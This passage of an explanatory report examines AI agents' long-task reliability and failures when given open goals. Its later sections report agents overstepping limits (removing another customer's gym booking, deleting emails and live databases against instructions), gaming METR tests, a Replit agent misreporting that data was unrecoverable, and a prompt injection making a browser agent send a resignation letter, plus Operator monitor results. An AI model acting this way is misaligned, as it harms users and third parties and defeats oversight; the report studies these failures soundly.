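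The agents did all the engineering. They surveyed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. Most of the collaborators Kirgis and colleagues surveyed beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they could not fix. The agents' first ideas were also sensible and resembled the original researchers' first approaches. But the researchers rejected both of the agents' papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

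The agents went wrong when their first ideas ran into trouble. One had set aside 42 hours for exploration but settled on a method after five. The other was supposed to design a detector for a particular kind of change in data. After a few weak attempts failed, it wrote a paper arguing that no such detector could work. Both agents had automated reviewers, which raised many of the same objections as the human experts and, like them, objected to hand-picked examples. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, but never started again with a better approach. They finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

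Kambhampati and colleagues had argued that models could not improve their plans by checking their own work because they could not recognise mistakes. Here the reviewing models did point out serious mistakes, but the agents could not tell which criticisms mattered most or what to do about them. The reviewers may also have been worse at judging papers than they seemed. They never approved a draft in the agents' own review process, so they might have rejected a good paper too.

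Two papers are a small sample. The graders knew that an AI had written the work, and they had spent months on their own answers to the same questions, which might have made them hard to please. The agents also had to produce a paper and could not just report failure. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that some of their core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without human help. However, they repeated one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software and saw most of the same failures. The human reviewers complained mainly about poor choices of data and experiments, which more time alone would not have fixed.

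The AI companies are more optimistic about their own research. In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days, under human direction. This definition doesn't include choosing what to study, and OpenAI says people still set its research priorities. Help Net Security, a trade publication, reported the same month that people had to intervene in over half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours. Even the successes therefore often included some human judgement.

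In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic made a claim that sounds stronger, that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development work, up from under 1% in February. At this level, which Anthropic calls AL4, Claude works under human supervision. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, so the result depends partly on what those models classify as leading. The percentage also doesn't show how often Claude chose a good direction. It doesn't contradict Kirgis and colleagues, since the work Claude leads could consist mostly of projects with clear measures of success.

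Choosing what is worth doing is therefore probably the weakest of the three abilities, but the evidence for this is weaker than the evidence that models can solve formal puzzles. It comes from a few simulated businesses, one real shop and two research questions, and there is no agreed way to measure success in them. The scores can't be compared directly, because a rejected paper and a failed block puzzle are different kinds of failure. The travel tests give some independent support, because when GPT-5.6 failed to plan a trip, it was usually because of something the traveller had not said. Planning around a late project depends on far more unstated information than planning a holiday.

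## Why does reliability fall as tasks get longer?

An assistant can fail while carrying out a good plan, and a longer plan gives it more chances to fail. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time, and every step has to work, it will finish a ten-step task about 90% of the time and a 50-step task about 61% of the time. At 95% a step, it will finish the ten-step task only about 60% of the time. Real agents don't follow this arithmetic exactly, because they can repair some mistakes and because one mistake can cause others. Success also falls with length in tests on realistic work, but researchers disagree about how it falls, which matters most to people who need an assistant to be right nearly every time.

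### The arithmetic of many steps

If an agent gets each step right with probability p, its chance of getting through n steps is pⁿ. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) use this to calculate that the agent can take ln(s)/ln(p) steps before its chance of success falls to s. An agent that is right 95% of the time has an even chance of finishing about 13 steps. At 99% it can manage about 69, and at 99.9% about 690. The improvement from 99% to 99.9% would barely show on a test of single steps, yet it makes the feasible task ten times longer. Sinha and colleagues argue that short tests therefore make progress look slower than it is.

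The formula assumes that the risk is the same at every step, that one step's result doesn't affect the next, and that the agent never repairs a mistake. If an agent gets 95% of steps right but notices and fixes four out of five of its mistakes, its effective success rate is 99% per step, and its chance of finishing ten steps rises from 60% to 90%.

An assistant can fix a mistake only while the mistake can still be undone. It can correct a wrong date in a draft schedule, but not in an email it has already sent. It should therefore be more reliable on a long task made up of drafts than on one made up of messages and payments.

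### When one mistake leads to another

Sinha and colleagues wanted to know whether models fail at long tasks because they plan badly or because they make mistakes carrying out the plan. They designed a task that needs no planning. The model gets a list of common five-letter words, each with a whole number between −99 and 99. In each turn the experimenters name a word, and the model has to look up its number and add it to a running total.

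They first tested two families of open models, with between 4 and 32 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), and told them to answer without writing out any working. All but the two smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn, but by turn 15 even the best had less than a 50% chance of having kept the total right. If its accuracy had stayed at 99% per turn, that chance would not have fallen below 50% until about turn 69. Its accuracy on individual turns was falling as the task went on, whereas people usually get better at a task with practice.

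To find out why, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the models' earlier answers. When they made all of these correct, models with more than 200 billion parameters were still almost perfect at turn 100. The more wrong answers they inserted, the worse the models did on later turns, and larger models were just as vulnerable. They call this effect self-conditioning. They think it happens because language models learn to continue a text in the most likely way, and a text full of mistakes is likely to continue with more of them.

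Reasoning models largely avoided this problem. In one model family, the versions that think before answering did equally well at turn 100 even when every earlier answer was wrong. Reasoning models could also do far more additions in a single turn. GPT-5 managed 2,176 with at least 80% accuracy and Claude 4 Sonnet managed 432, while large models that answered directly failed beyond about six. These models are all from 2025, so the exact figures are dated.

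The result shows that a model can fail at a long task even when it has a perfect plan, though Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that adding up numbers is much simpler than an assistant's work. The result also suggests that self-conditioning is less of a threat to assistants built on reasoning models, but mistakes can still spread through the work itself. If an assistant records that the supplier's drawing will arrive on Friday when it has already come, everything it schedules after that will be wrong, however carefully it reasons about each step.

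### Measuring length in human time

Steps are an awkward unit for measuring realistic work because one agent may do in one step what another does in twenty. METR, a research nonprofit, measures a task's length by how long a skilled person needs to do it. It described the method in Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*.

METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to do its tasks as quickly as they can, and for most tasks it averages the times of those who succeed. An agent then attempts each task six times. METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human time. The agent's 50% time horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%. The 80% horizon comes from the same curve, so it is always shorter.

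A 16-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people about 16 hours, not to how long an agent can work alone. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. METR would count a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, not as one long task. By that standard, a dot that checks apartment listings every day for a month is doing a short task 30 times. The sales proposal is closer to a long task, because each revision depends on the earlier ones.

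Kwa and colleagues estimated a horizon of about 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3 and found that the best models' horizons had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. METR's later fit for models since 2023 gives a doubling time of about 129 days, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, a reference page that reproduces figures from METR's data file.

The longest horizon in that file belongs to an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which METR added in May 2026. METR described its 50% horizon as "at least 16 hours". The fitted value was 17.4 hours, with an uncertainty range of 8.5 to 55 hours. Only five of the 228 tasks in the suite take a person 16 hours or more, so METR warns that measurements above that length are unreliable. The model's 80% horizon was about 3 hours 6 minutes.

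Cheating makes the longest horizons even harder to measure. METR tried to test OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and found that the model sometimes got a passing score without doing the task as intended. Metavert reports that the model's 50% horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted those runs as failures, 71 hours if it left them out, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR did not consider any of these figures robust. Its reviewers had already judged that at least 16% of apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours were illegitimate.

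METR responded with a new set of tests in November, which Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) describe in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review report, the new set includes more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than those in the old one. Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models remained weaker at tasks requiring judgment than at coding. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff considered none of the designs useful.

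A horizon on METR's main suite is weak evidence of how long an assistant can manage somebody's affairs. The tasks are mostly software work with clear instructions and automatic scoring, and the human times are for skilled people new to the project. METR has found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and it expects horizons to differ enormously between kinds of work. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (METR, 2025) noted that agents could not reliably do even relatively low-skill computer work such as remote executive assistance. Models have improved greatly since then, but METR's newer software scores don't measure how much better they have become at that kind of work.

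Difficulty doesn't rise evenly with task length. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 models and found that tasks that take humans 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for the models. An agent whose time horizon grows from 3 minutes to 30 has therefore improved much less than one whose horizon grows from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both horizons grew tenfold.

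### Do agents have a half-life?

METR's curve describes how success falls but doesn't explain why. Toby Ord, a researcher at the University of Oxford, suggests a simple explanation in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). He proposes that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute the task would take a human, just as a radioactive atom has a constant chance of decaying. The 50% horizon would then be the agent's half-life. An agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work would have a 25% chance of completing two days' work.

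Under this model, the chance of finishing a task of length t is 0.5 raised to the power t/h, where h is the 50% horizon. Setting that chance equal to p and solving for t gives the horizon at any other success rate:

horizon at success rate p = 50% horizon × ln(p) / ln(0.5)

The 80% horizon should therefore be about a third of the 50% horizon, the 90% horizon about a seventh, and the 99% horizon about a seventieth. Ord thought the model, with one adjustable number instead of two, fitted METR's early data about as well as METR's own curve did. The fit also suggested that agents were not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes.

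Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, fits the constant-hazard model poorly. METR first estimated Opus 4.5's 50% horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes. Under the constant-hazard model, that implies an 80% horizon of about 93 minutes, but METR's estimate was 27 minutes.

Part of that gap came from how METR measured it. METR has since enlarged its task suite and corrected a mistake in its curve-fitting. Opus 4.5's 50% horizon is now about 4.9 hours, almost unchanged, but its 80% horizon is now about 49 minutes. The table applies Ord's formula to the six recent models whose figures Metavert lists.

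| Model | METR's 50% horizon | 80% horizon predicted by Ord's formula | METR's 80% horizon (95% range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.9 hours | 95 min | 49 min (21–105 min) |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.9 hours | 114 min | 66 min (32–132 min) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12.0 hours | 232 min | 70 min (27–170 min) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.4 hours | 124 min | 90 min (52–159 min) |
| GPT-5.4 | 5.7 hours | 110 min | 54 min (24–109 min) |
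| Claude Mythos Preview (early) | 17.4 hours | 5.6 hours | 3.1 hours (1.6–6.7 hours) |

The prediction is too long for all six models. For four of them, it still falls within METR's range, so their results alone wouldn't refute the formula. The six results also aren't independent, since the models attempted the same tasks. But the predictions all err in the same direction, which suggests that assuming a constant failure rate is too simple.

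Ord had already abandoned the assumption of a constant failure rate by February 2026. Hamilton (2026), in *Peto's paradox and the future of AI agents*, had fitted a more flexible curve, the Weibull distribution, which lets the failure rate rise or fall as a task goes on. This curve has an extra parameter, k, which is 1 if the rate is constant and below 1 if it falls. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Ord reports that k was below 1 for every model, typically around 0.6, and about 0.37 for people. He concluded that an agent's risk of failing falls as it gets further into a task.

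On this curve, the 80% horizon equals the 50% horizon multiplied by Ord's ratio of about a third raised to the power 1/k. With k at 0.6, the predicted 80% horizon for Opus 4.5 is about 44 minutes, which is close to METR's current estimate of 49 minutes but well above its original estimate of 27. Ord was puzzled that Hamilton's estimate of k for Opus 4.5 was so ordinary when the model's 80% horizon was so short, and he suspected that there was too little data on any single model. METR's later revision makes that explanation more plausible.

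The two curves differ most at very high success rates. From a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, the constant-rate formula gives a 99% horizon of about 4 minutes, while the Weibull with k at 0.6 gives about 15 seconds. Both figures are extrapolations. METR doesn't report a 99% horizon, because measuring one would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could ruin the result. Ord found that the Weibull and the type of curve METR uses fitted the data about equally well, but the Weibull's 99% horizon was a twentieth as long. He called horizons at this success rate "deeply uncertain".

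Ord had suggested another possible explanation for the curve's shape in a footnote to his 2025 paper. METR uses different tasks at different lengths, so the curve could flatten because easy and hard tasks are mixed together. Suppose an agent fails at a steady 1% a minute on familiar work and 10% a minute on unfamiliar work. Most of its failures on short tasks will be on unfamiliar work. By the time tasks last an hour, it already fails almost all the unfamiliar ones, so making tasks longer still mainly adds failures on familiar work, where the risk is lower. Its average failure rate per minute therefore seems to fall as tasks get longer, even though neither underlying rate has changed.

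*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows mathematically that measuring the curve more precisely can't solve this problem. Weibull curves with k below 1 are compatible with failure rates that fall, stay constant or rise within each task. Telling these apart requires looking at what happens when an agent repeats the same task.

### Succeeding every time

People who use an assistant for the same job every week need it to work every week. Yao and colleagues introduced a measure of this, pass^k, in 2024 with tau-bench, a test of agents in customer-service conversations. Pass^k is the chance that an agent succeeds at the same task on all k tries, while an older measure, pass@k, is the chance that it succeeds at least once. As k grows, pass@k rises and pass^k falls. Pass@k fits an assistant that writes five drafts of a letter for the user to choose from, since one good draft is enough,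 but pass^k is the better measure for one that sends an invoice every week, since every invoice has to be right.

Two agents with the same average success rate can differ greatly on pass^k, the chance of succeeding on all k tries at a task. Suppose one agent always succeeds on half its tasks and always fails on the rest, while the other has a 50% chance on every task. Both score 50% on a single try. On four tries, the first agent succeeds every time on 50% of tasks and the second on about 6%.

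Real agents fall between these extremes. In METR's analysis of tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it had a 50% chance of success on each attempt at the mixed tasks, it would succeed four times in a row on about 35% of all the tasks. Nguyen and Fithian report that across METR's data, 83% of the sets of repeated runs either all succeeded or all failed, compared with about 60% expected if the runs were independent.

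If an assistant's failures are concentrated in particular tasks, users can learn which tasks not to give it. But asking it to retry those tasks won't help much, and neither will a longer time limit if it can't do part of the work.

Repeated runs can also test the constant-rate model while allowing for some tasks being harder than others. If the failure rate is constant within each task, doing a task twice should be exactly as hard for an agent as doing one twice as long, so requiring four successes in a row should make its horizon four times shorter. Merlet Echavarría, in *The reliability gap* (2026), found that it became only about 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter on average in METR's data, as Zhao reports.

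Zhao's analysis found no good evidence that failure rates fall over the course of a task. For the five strongest models in METR's older data, the rate appeared to rise. In the newer data, the result depended on how METR had obtained the human completion times. When the analysis included only tasks that people had completed while being timed, none of the ten strongest models showed a clear rise.

Even in the older data, a rising failure rate could mean that agents become more likely to fail as a task goes on, which would fit the idea that mistakes accumulate. Or human time may be a poor measure of difficulty for agents, so that tasks that take people longer are disproportionately hard for agents from the start. METR never tests the same task at several lengths, so its data can't distinguish between these explanations. The analysis also assumes that repeated runs don't share hidden problems,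 such as a faulty computer, which could make their results agree more often. The analysis undermines Ord's conclusion that agents become less likely to fail as they go along, but it doesn't justify returning to his original model.

Agents are becoming more reliable at any given task length, but the gap between their 50% and 80% horizons isn't closing. In METR's first study, the 50% horizon doubled every 212 days and the 80% horizon every 213, and METR still finds the two trends very similar. In the table above, the 80% horizon is roughly four to ten times shorter than the 50% horizon. If horizons keep doubling every 129 days, the best models will need about eight to fourteen months to reach 80% reliability on tasks they now complete half the time.

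The 80% horizon still averages over different tasks, so it doesn't show whether an agent gets the same result each time it attempts the same task. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2026) measures the consistency of outcomes separately. Readers found a mistake in how an early preprint calculated consistency, so comparisons should use the later version. An agent that always fails is perfectly consistent, so the measure is most informative when comparing agents with similar average success.

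### Almost finished

A long task can go wrong near the end, after an agent has done most of the work. *OSWorld 2.0* tests agents on 108 long professional tasks on a desktop computer. The median task takes a person about 1.6 hours, and most involve moving information between at least two apps or services. Agents take more than 250 steps per task on average, compared with fewer than 30 in the first version of the test (Yuan et al., 2026).

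An agent that gets 99% of steps right and never repairs a mistake would complete about 74% of 30-step tasks but only 8% of 250-step tasks. It would need to get about 99.7% of steps right to complete half of the 250-step tasks. Agents that exceed these completion rates on OSWorld 2.0 must be repairing mistakes, making fewer of them, or taking steps that don't all need to succeed.

Researchers can score such a test by binary accuracy, which is all-or-nothing, like TravelPlanner's scoring, or by partial accuracy, which gives credit for the parts the agent got right. An agent that completes nine of ten equally weighted parts of every job has a partial accuracy of 90% and a binary accuracy of zero. Partial accuracy helps developers see whether agents are improving, but a user who asks an assistant to rearrange a week of meetings may be worse off than before if it moves all but one and leaves a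 clash.

Results under the same scoring rule can also reflect different conditions. *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026), a paper about software that manages agents on long tasks, reports both kinds of accuracy on OSWorld 2.0. Its agent could run commands directly, whereas most of the official comparison agents could only click, type and drag on the screen. When a task required information or permission from the user, a language model played the user. That makes the test repeatable, but a real user might be slow to answer, or give permission without reading the question.

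### Length in everyday work

Companies have begun to publish success rates from their own work, on tasks that weren't designed as tests. OpenAI estimated in its November 2026 update, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, that its agents succeeded on 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of those that would take four to eight. In March, the figures were 23% and 13%.

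Success fell with length, but less steeply than a constant failure rate would predict. At a constant rate, doubling the length of a task would square the chance of success, turning 46% into about 21%. The decline may be less steep because researchers give agents long tasks only when they expect the agents to succeed, or because the type of work matters as much as the length. Agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but on only 35% of those that involved launching them. Similarly, an assistant might be able to monitor a project for weeks but not start one properly.

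These success rates are lower than METR's horizons might lead people to expect. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam estimates that agents reach 80% success only on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure includes an upward adjustment he made for unclear requests and faulty tools. Naam is a commentator who argues that forecasts of AI progress are exaggerated, and his figures depend on how each company judges success and estimates human time. They also come from AI research, where an expert who knows the project may finish a task much faster than METR's newcomers would. This difference could explain much of the gap, since METR's times can be up to ten times longer than an expert's. An assistant's user is usually an expert on their own calendar and projects, so a job that takes them ten minutes may be much harder for the assistant than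 its length suggests.

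## What goes wrong when an assistant is given a goal instead of an instruction?

An assistant can achieve what its user wanted and still cause harm, because a goal doesn't specify how to reach it. An instruction like "Cancel my three o'clock class" tells the assistant what to do, while a goal like "Get me into Thursday's class" leaves it to infer which methods the user would accept. Since July 2025, several people have reported that their own agents inferred badly or lost track of a limit the user had set. Agents can also follow instructions in text that somebody else wrote, and developers don't expect to eliminate this problem.

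### Why a goal leaves room for harm

If Thursday's gym class is full, an assistant asked to book it could join the waiting list, watch for cancellations, try another gym or remove another customer's booking. A human assistant would rule out the last option without asking, because most people know how a queue works. Users rarely state such limits, partly because everyone they normally deal with shares them and partly because they can't foresee every option. As The Indian Express puts it, it is unclear how much of the process a user hands over along with the task. TechRadar's *AI can be dangerous without being evil* gives two hypothetical examples. An agent reviewing someone's finances might decide to move money, and one arranging a meeting might put private details in the invitation because they seem like useful context.

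The question of which methods a user would approve of often arises only when the ordinary one fails. If an assistant is asked to get someone into a class that has free places, it books one without considering alternatives. Once it meets an obstacle, it looks for other ways to reach the goal, and its access to accounts and software usually allows more of them than the user would approve of.

An assistant given a goal can go wrong in four ways, illustrated here with the late project from earlier. It may misunderstand the goal, for example by moving the deadline when the user wanted the team to work faster. It may understand the goal but use means outside its scope, such as searching a colleague's private mail for the missing drawing. It may forget an instruction during a long task, for example by emailing the supplier on the third day when the user had told it on the first day not to. Or it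 may follow instructions in text that the user didn't write, for example by approving an invoice because the supplier's email contained an instruction to do so.

An assistant given a goal may misread the request, ignore a limit, lose the instruction that set the limit or follow a stranger's order, and the damage can look the same in each case. If it sends an email it shouldn't have sent, the user can't tell from the email which of these happened. The cause matters because a clearer request would help if the assistant misunderstood the goal, but not if the software later dropped an instruction.

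### The gym waiting list

The best-known case of an agent using unacceptable means involves a man whom ABC News, Australia's public broadcaster, called Andrew. According to Information Age, he asked an agent to book his morning workouts. The agent ran on OpenClaw, software that connects a language model to a person's apps and accounts. It reported that it could book classes well beyond the gym's normal limit. Andrew was fourth on the waiting list for one class, so he asked whether it could also move him up. The agent replied that it had tested this on the person in first place, whose reservation was now gone, and that Andrew was now third. He asked it to put the other customer back, and it said it couldn't.

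ASD (2026), the Australian government's signals intelligence and cyber security agency, cited the case as an example of specification gaming, in which an agent finds a shortcut that technically achieves an objective but conflicts with the user's intent. Of the four failures, the agent's main one was using means outside its scope, because Andrew had not agreed to remove anybody.

There was probably some misunderstanding too. Andrew asked whether a move was possible, and the agent treated the question as permission to try it. A reader of *AI Genie in the Wild*, a post by the security technologist Bruce Schneier (2026), asked why Andrew was alarmed when he had asked to move up. The objection is reasonable, because unless other people drop out, anyone who moves up a waiting list does so at someone else's expense. ASD lists ambiguous instructions and poorly enforced boundaries among the things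 that make unsafe actions more likely.

The evidence for this case is weak. Andrew works for a company that sells AI products to other businesses, which made many readers suspicious. ASD relied on ABC's report. Peter Steinberger, who created OpenClaw, told Information Age that the latest models from the leading laboratories would usually refuse to do this. Andrew was reportedly using Anthropic's Claude, but nobody has specified which version. Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) treats the episode as minor compared with what laboratories have disclosed about their own agents.

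### The emails that should have waited

Summer Yue's job as director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence laboratory is to make AI systems do what people intend. In February 2026 she asked an OpenClaw agent to look through her inbox and suggest what to archive or delete. According to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, she added "don't action until I tell you to". The agent deleted hundreds of emails anyway. Yue couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer it was working on.

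Yue's instruction was clear, and the agent had followed it for weeks on a small test inbox. Yue thinks the agent stopped following it because her real inbox was larger. A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once. When a long session reaches that limit, the software compresses the earlier text, a process called compaction. Yue says her instruction was lost during compaction, so the model kept sorting emails without the sentence that told it to wait.

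If Yue is right, the agent no longer had her instruction, so it could have gone wrong without misjudging what she would accept. But she wasn't certain. She had earlier deleted all the instructions she could find that told the agent to be proactive, and she said she might have missed one. If she did, conflicting instructions may have contributed.

Accounts of the outcome differ. The *Summer Yue* page of the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures, records that the agent reportedly tried to delete her emails despite commands to stop. Windows Central describes a completed mass deletion but does not report whether she recovered the emails.

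Afterwards the agent apologised and wrote that it had saved a rule to its memory requiring it to show its plan and get approval before acting. A rule stored outside the conversation should survive the next compression. But like a dot's Custom Rules, it gives weaker protection than removing the agent's ability to delete emails.

### Two deleted databases

On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company whose software handles bookings, payments and customer records for car rental firms. The founder, Jer Crane, was using an agent from Cursor that ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* reports that the agent was working in a test version of the software, where mistakes shouldn't affect customers. When it had a problem with its login details, it tried to fix it by deleting stored data. The data belonged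 to the live system, and the backups were deleted too. Rental firms lost reservations, and some couldn't find records for customers who had come to collect their cars.

The agent could do this because it found a digital access key in an unrelated file. The key, from the database's host, Railway, gave access to everything in the customer's account, far more than the work required. Railway's account of the incident, given in Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, agrees with Crane's on the main point, that nobody told the agent to delete a database. The agent treated deletion as a reasonable step towards fixing something else.

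The agent again used means outside its scope, and its mistake about which system the data belonged to made this worse. If the data had belonged only to the test version, the agent would still have used a key that nobody had given it for that purpose, but probably nobody would have heard about it.

At first Crane thought the loss was permanent and began rebuilding records from payments, calendars and emails. Railway then restored the data from its own copies, and Crane announced the recovery on 27 April, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026). Railway's website had always given customers 48 hours to reverse a deletion, but deletions sent directly by software took effect at once. Railway has since applied the delay to those too. Abdelwahab argues that the delay matters more with agents because an agent tends to carry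 on after a mistake and may make things worse, whereas a person who notices one tends to stop and ask for help. He is describing his company's experience and gives no figures.

A similar deletion had happened nine months earlier. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, who runs a community for software businesses, was trying out a coding agent from Replit. Fortune (2025) reports that he had declared a freeze on changes to the live system. The agent deleted the live database anyway, including records of more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies. It then told Lemkin that the usual way of restoring the data wouldn't work, but he tried it and got the data back.

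Lemkin reported the deletion in a series of posts, and Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed it and called it unacceptable. That confirmation makes the incident better evidence than the gym story, which depends on one man's account. The agent clearly acted outside its scope. The reason is less clear, because a model can break a rule whether or not the rule is still in its input. Masad announced a stricter separation between test and live databases, and a mode in which the agent can discuss plans but not carry them out.

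When the users asked what had happened, Replit's agent wrote that it had panicked, and Cursor's wrote that it had guessed when it should have checked. These confessions are poor evidence of the cause. As Live Science points out, a language model generates such text from patterns in its training data and the conversation so far, and an angry question makes an apology likely. Replit's agent also made a false claim that Lemkin could check, about whether he could recover the data.

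### When an assistant obeys someone else's text

In the cases above, only the user gave the assistant instructions. Prompt injection is text in a page, message or file that an assistant wrongly treats as an instruction. A person who opens an email that says "forward this to your bank" can see that the sender wrote it, but a language model receives the email and the user's request as parts of one body of text and has to work out which instructions to follow.

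eWeek's *OpenAI Steps Up Security For ChatGPT Atlas* describes a serious failure that OpenAI demonstrated in its own browser agent. An automated attacker planted an email in a test user's inbox. When the user asked the agent to draft an out-of-office reply, the agent read the planted email, followed the instructions hidden in it and sent a letter of resignation to the user's chief executive. The agent had permission to use the mailbox, and the request was already clear, so better wording would probably not have prevented the mistake.

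Web pages carry the same risk. Macquarie University's *OpenClaw and the security risks of AI frenzy* explains that hidden text on a page could get a personal agent to reveal its user's data. Broad plans increase this risk because the assistant has to read more. It may need no outside text to add a given meeting to a calendar, but to rescue a late project it might read hundreds of emails, several suppliers' websites and a folder of shared documents, and strangers can add text to some of these.

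The arithmetic is the same as for the steps of a long task. If each hostile text has a probability p of succeeding, the chance that at least one of n succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. At a 1% success rate, the chance for 50 hostile texts is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39%.

This calculation counts only hostile texts, but most pages are harmless. If one page in 1,000 is hostile and the success rate is the same, an assistant that reads 500 pages has only about a 0.5% chance of falling for an attack. The calculation also assumes that the encounters are independent. If all 50 texts are copies of one attack, the assistant may resist every copy or fall for the first, so the overall risk could be much closer to 1%. However, an attacker who has the user's email address can send messages directly, without waiting for the assistant to visit a page, and keep changing them until one works.

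OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (January 2025) reports a prompt injection test of Operator, an early agent that used a web browser. The test used 31 scenarios that had fooled earlier versions of the model. Without protection, the model was susceptible in 62% of them. Adding written warnings to its instructions reduced this to 47%, and the final model, with further protections, was susceptible in 23%. OpenAI reviewed the remaining failures by hand and considered only one truly concerning.

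A separate monitor watched the screen and paused the agent if it detected a possible attack. It caught 76 of the 77 attacks that testers had devised. The testers had found some of its weaknesses earlier, and OpenAI raised its detection rate from 79% to 99% in one day by updating it against newly discovered attacks. This shows that developers can fix known weaknesses quickly, but also that the monitor missed about a fifth of the attacks before the update.

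The monitor also raised a false alarm on 46 of 13,704 harmless screens, or about 0.3%. At that rate, a task with 250 screens would have about a 57% chance of at least one unnecessary pause, if the alarms were independent. Longer plans therefore bring more false alarms as well as more attacks.

These rates are nearly two years old and come from a model based on GPT-4o, so they can't be used to predict how often a dot would fail today. They also don't measure the risk to an ordinary Operator user. OpenAI chose scenarios that had worked before, which makes them harder than random web pages, but a fixed test doesn't include attackers who adapt to the latest defences.

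OpenAI has continued to train its agents against prompt injection, but it called the problem "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", as Fortune (2025) reported in December, and compared it to scams aimed at people. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) acknowledges that a browser agent becomes a more valuable target as it helps users with more of their work. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre also warned in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully mitigated, because current language models don't enforce a boundary between instructions and data.

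If they are right, developers also have to limit what an assistant can do after an attack succeeds. OpenAI's read-only rule for dots' unprompted research does this, because it still holds if a hostile email fools the dot.

### How often do these failures happen?

These stories are weak evidence of how often agents fail. People give agents so many tasks that a handful of dramatic failures could occur even if agents almost never fail. Dramatic cases also spread more widely, especially when the victim is a safety researcher who jokes about her own mistake.

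This is correct about frequency. But undramatic failures rarely become public, and users may not notice some of them, so a count of news reports could be misleading and far too low. The AI Incident Database has the same limitation, because it collects reports of failures without recording how many tasks agents completed safely. The study of Perplexity's Comet browser counted what people asked the agent to do, but not how often it did something they would have forbidden.

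Operator's system card describes a test in which OpenAI ran the model without its safeguards on 100 tasks like those it expected from users, such as shopping and managing email. The model made 13 errors that caused some nuisance, eight of which were easy to reverse within minutes. The other five were at least partly irreversible or possibly severe: the model sent an email to the wrong person, twice removed labels from emails in bulk, put the wrong date on a medication reminder and ordered the wrong food.

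Because the test covered only 100 tasks, the true rate of these more serious errors could plausibly be from about 2% to 11%. OpenAI estimated that its safeguards, mainly asking the user to confirm, reduced the risk by about 90%. If serious errors fell by the same proportion, about one task in 200 would still have gone seriously wrong.

Most of the five were mistakes in carrying out a request, and an assistant limited to single actions could make them too. They don't show how often an agent with a broad goal chooses methods its user would reject. OpenAI's later test of whether dots exceed their authorisation addresses that question more directly.

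An agent's track record is useful evidence only if it comes from work similar to what the agent will do next. Yue's agent had worked well for several weeks, but its inbox was too small to trigger the compression that she blames for the failure. More weeks on the same inbox would have lengthened the record without testing how the agent handled compression.

Even a very low error rate can matter to someone who delegates constantly. Suppose an agent makes a serious mistake on one task in 10,000, and its user gives it ten tasks a day. If the mistakes are independent, the user has about a 31% chance of at least one within a year.

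## When should an assistant act, ask or hold back?

An assistant given many jobs a day will eventually propose something bad, and the usual safeguard is to make it ask first. Asking makes sense if a mistake would do much more harm than the interruption and the user is likely to notice the mistake. A Microsoft researcher made this a rule in 1999, and it still works well for small jobs such as booking a meeting. It is harder to apply to larger plans, because people approve many things they never asked for, and agents are bad at predicting when they will fail.

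### A rule from a calendar program

LookOut was an experimental addition to Outlook, Microsoft's mail and calendar program. When the user opened an email, LookOut used a text classifier to estimate the chance that they wanted to schedule something. The classifier was trained on about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to scheduling. Eric Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* describes how LookOut then chose between doing nothing, asking whether the user wanted help, and opening the calendar and filling in an appointment, which the user could correct before saving.

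Horvitz gave a value to each combination of what the software did and what the user wanted, and the software picked the option with the highest value on average. A simplified version needs only four quantities:

- p is the chance that the user wants the action
- B is the benefit of acting if they do
- C is the cost of acting if they don't
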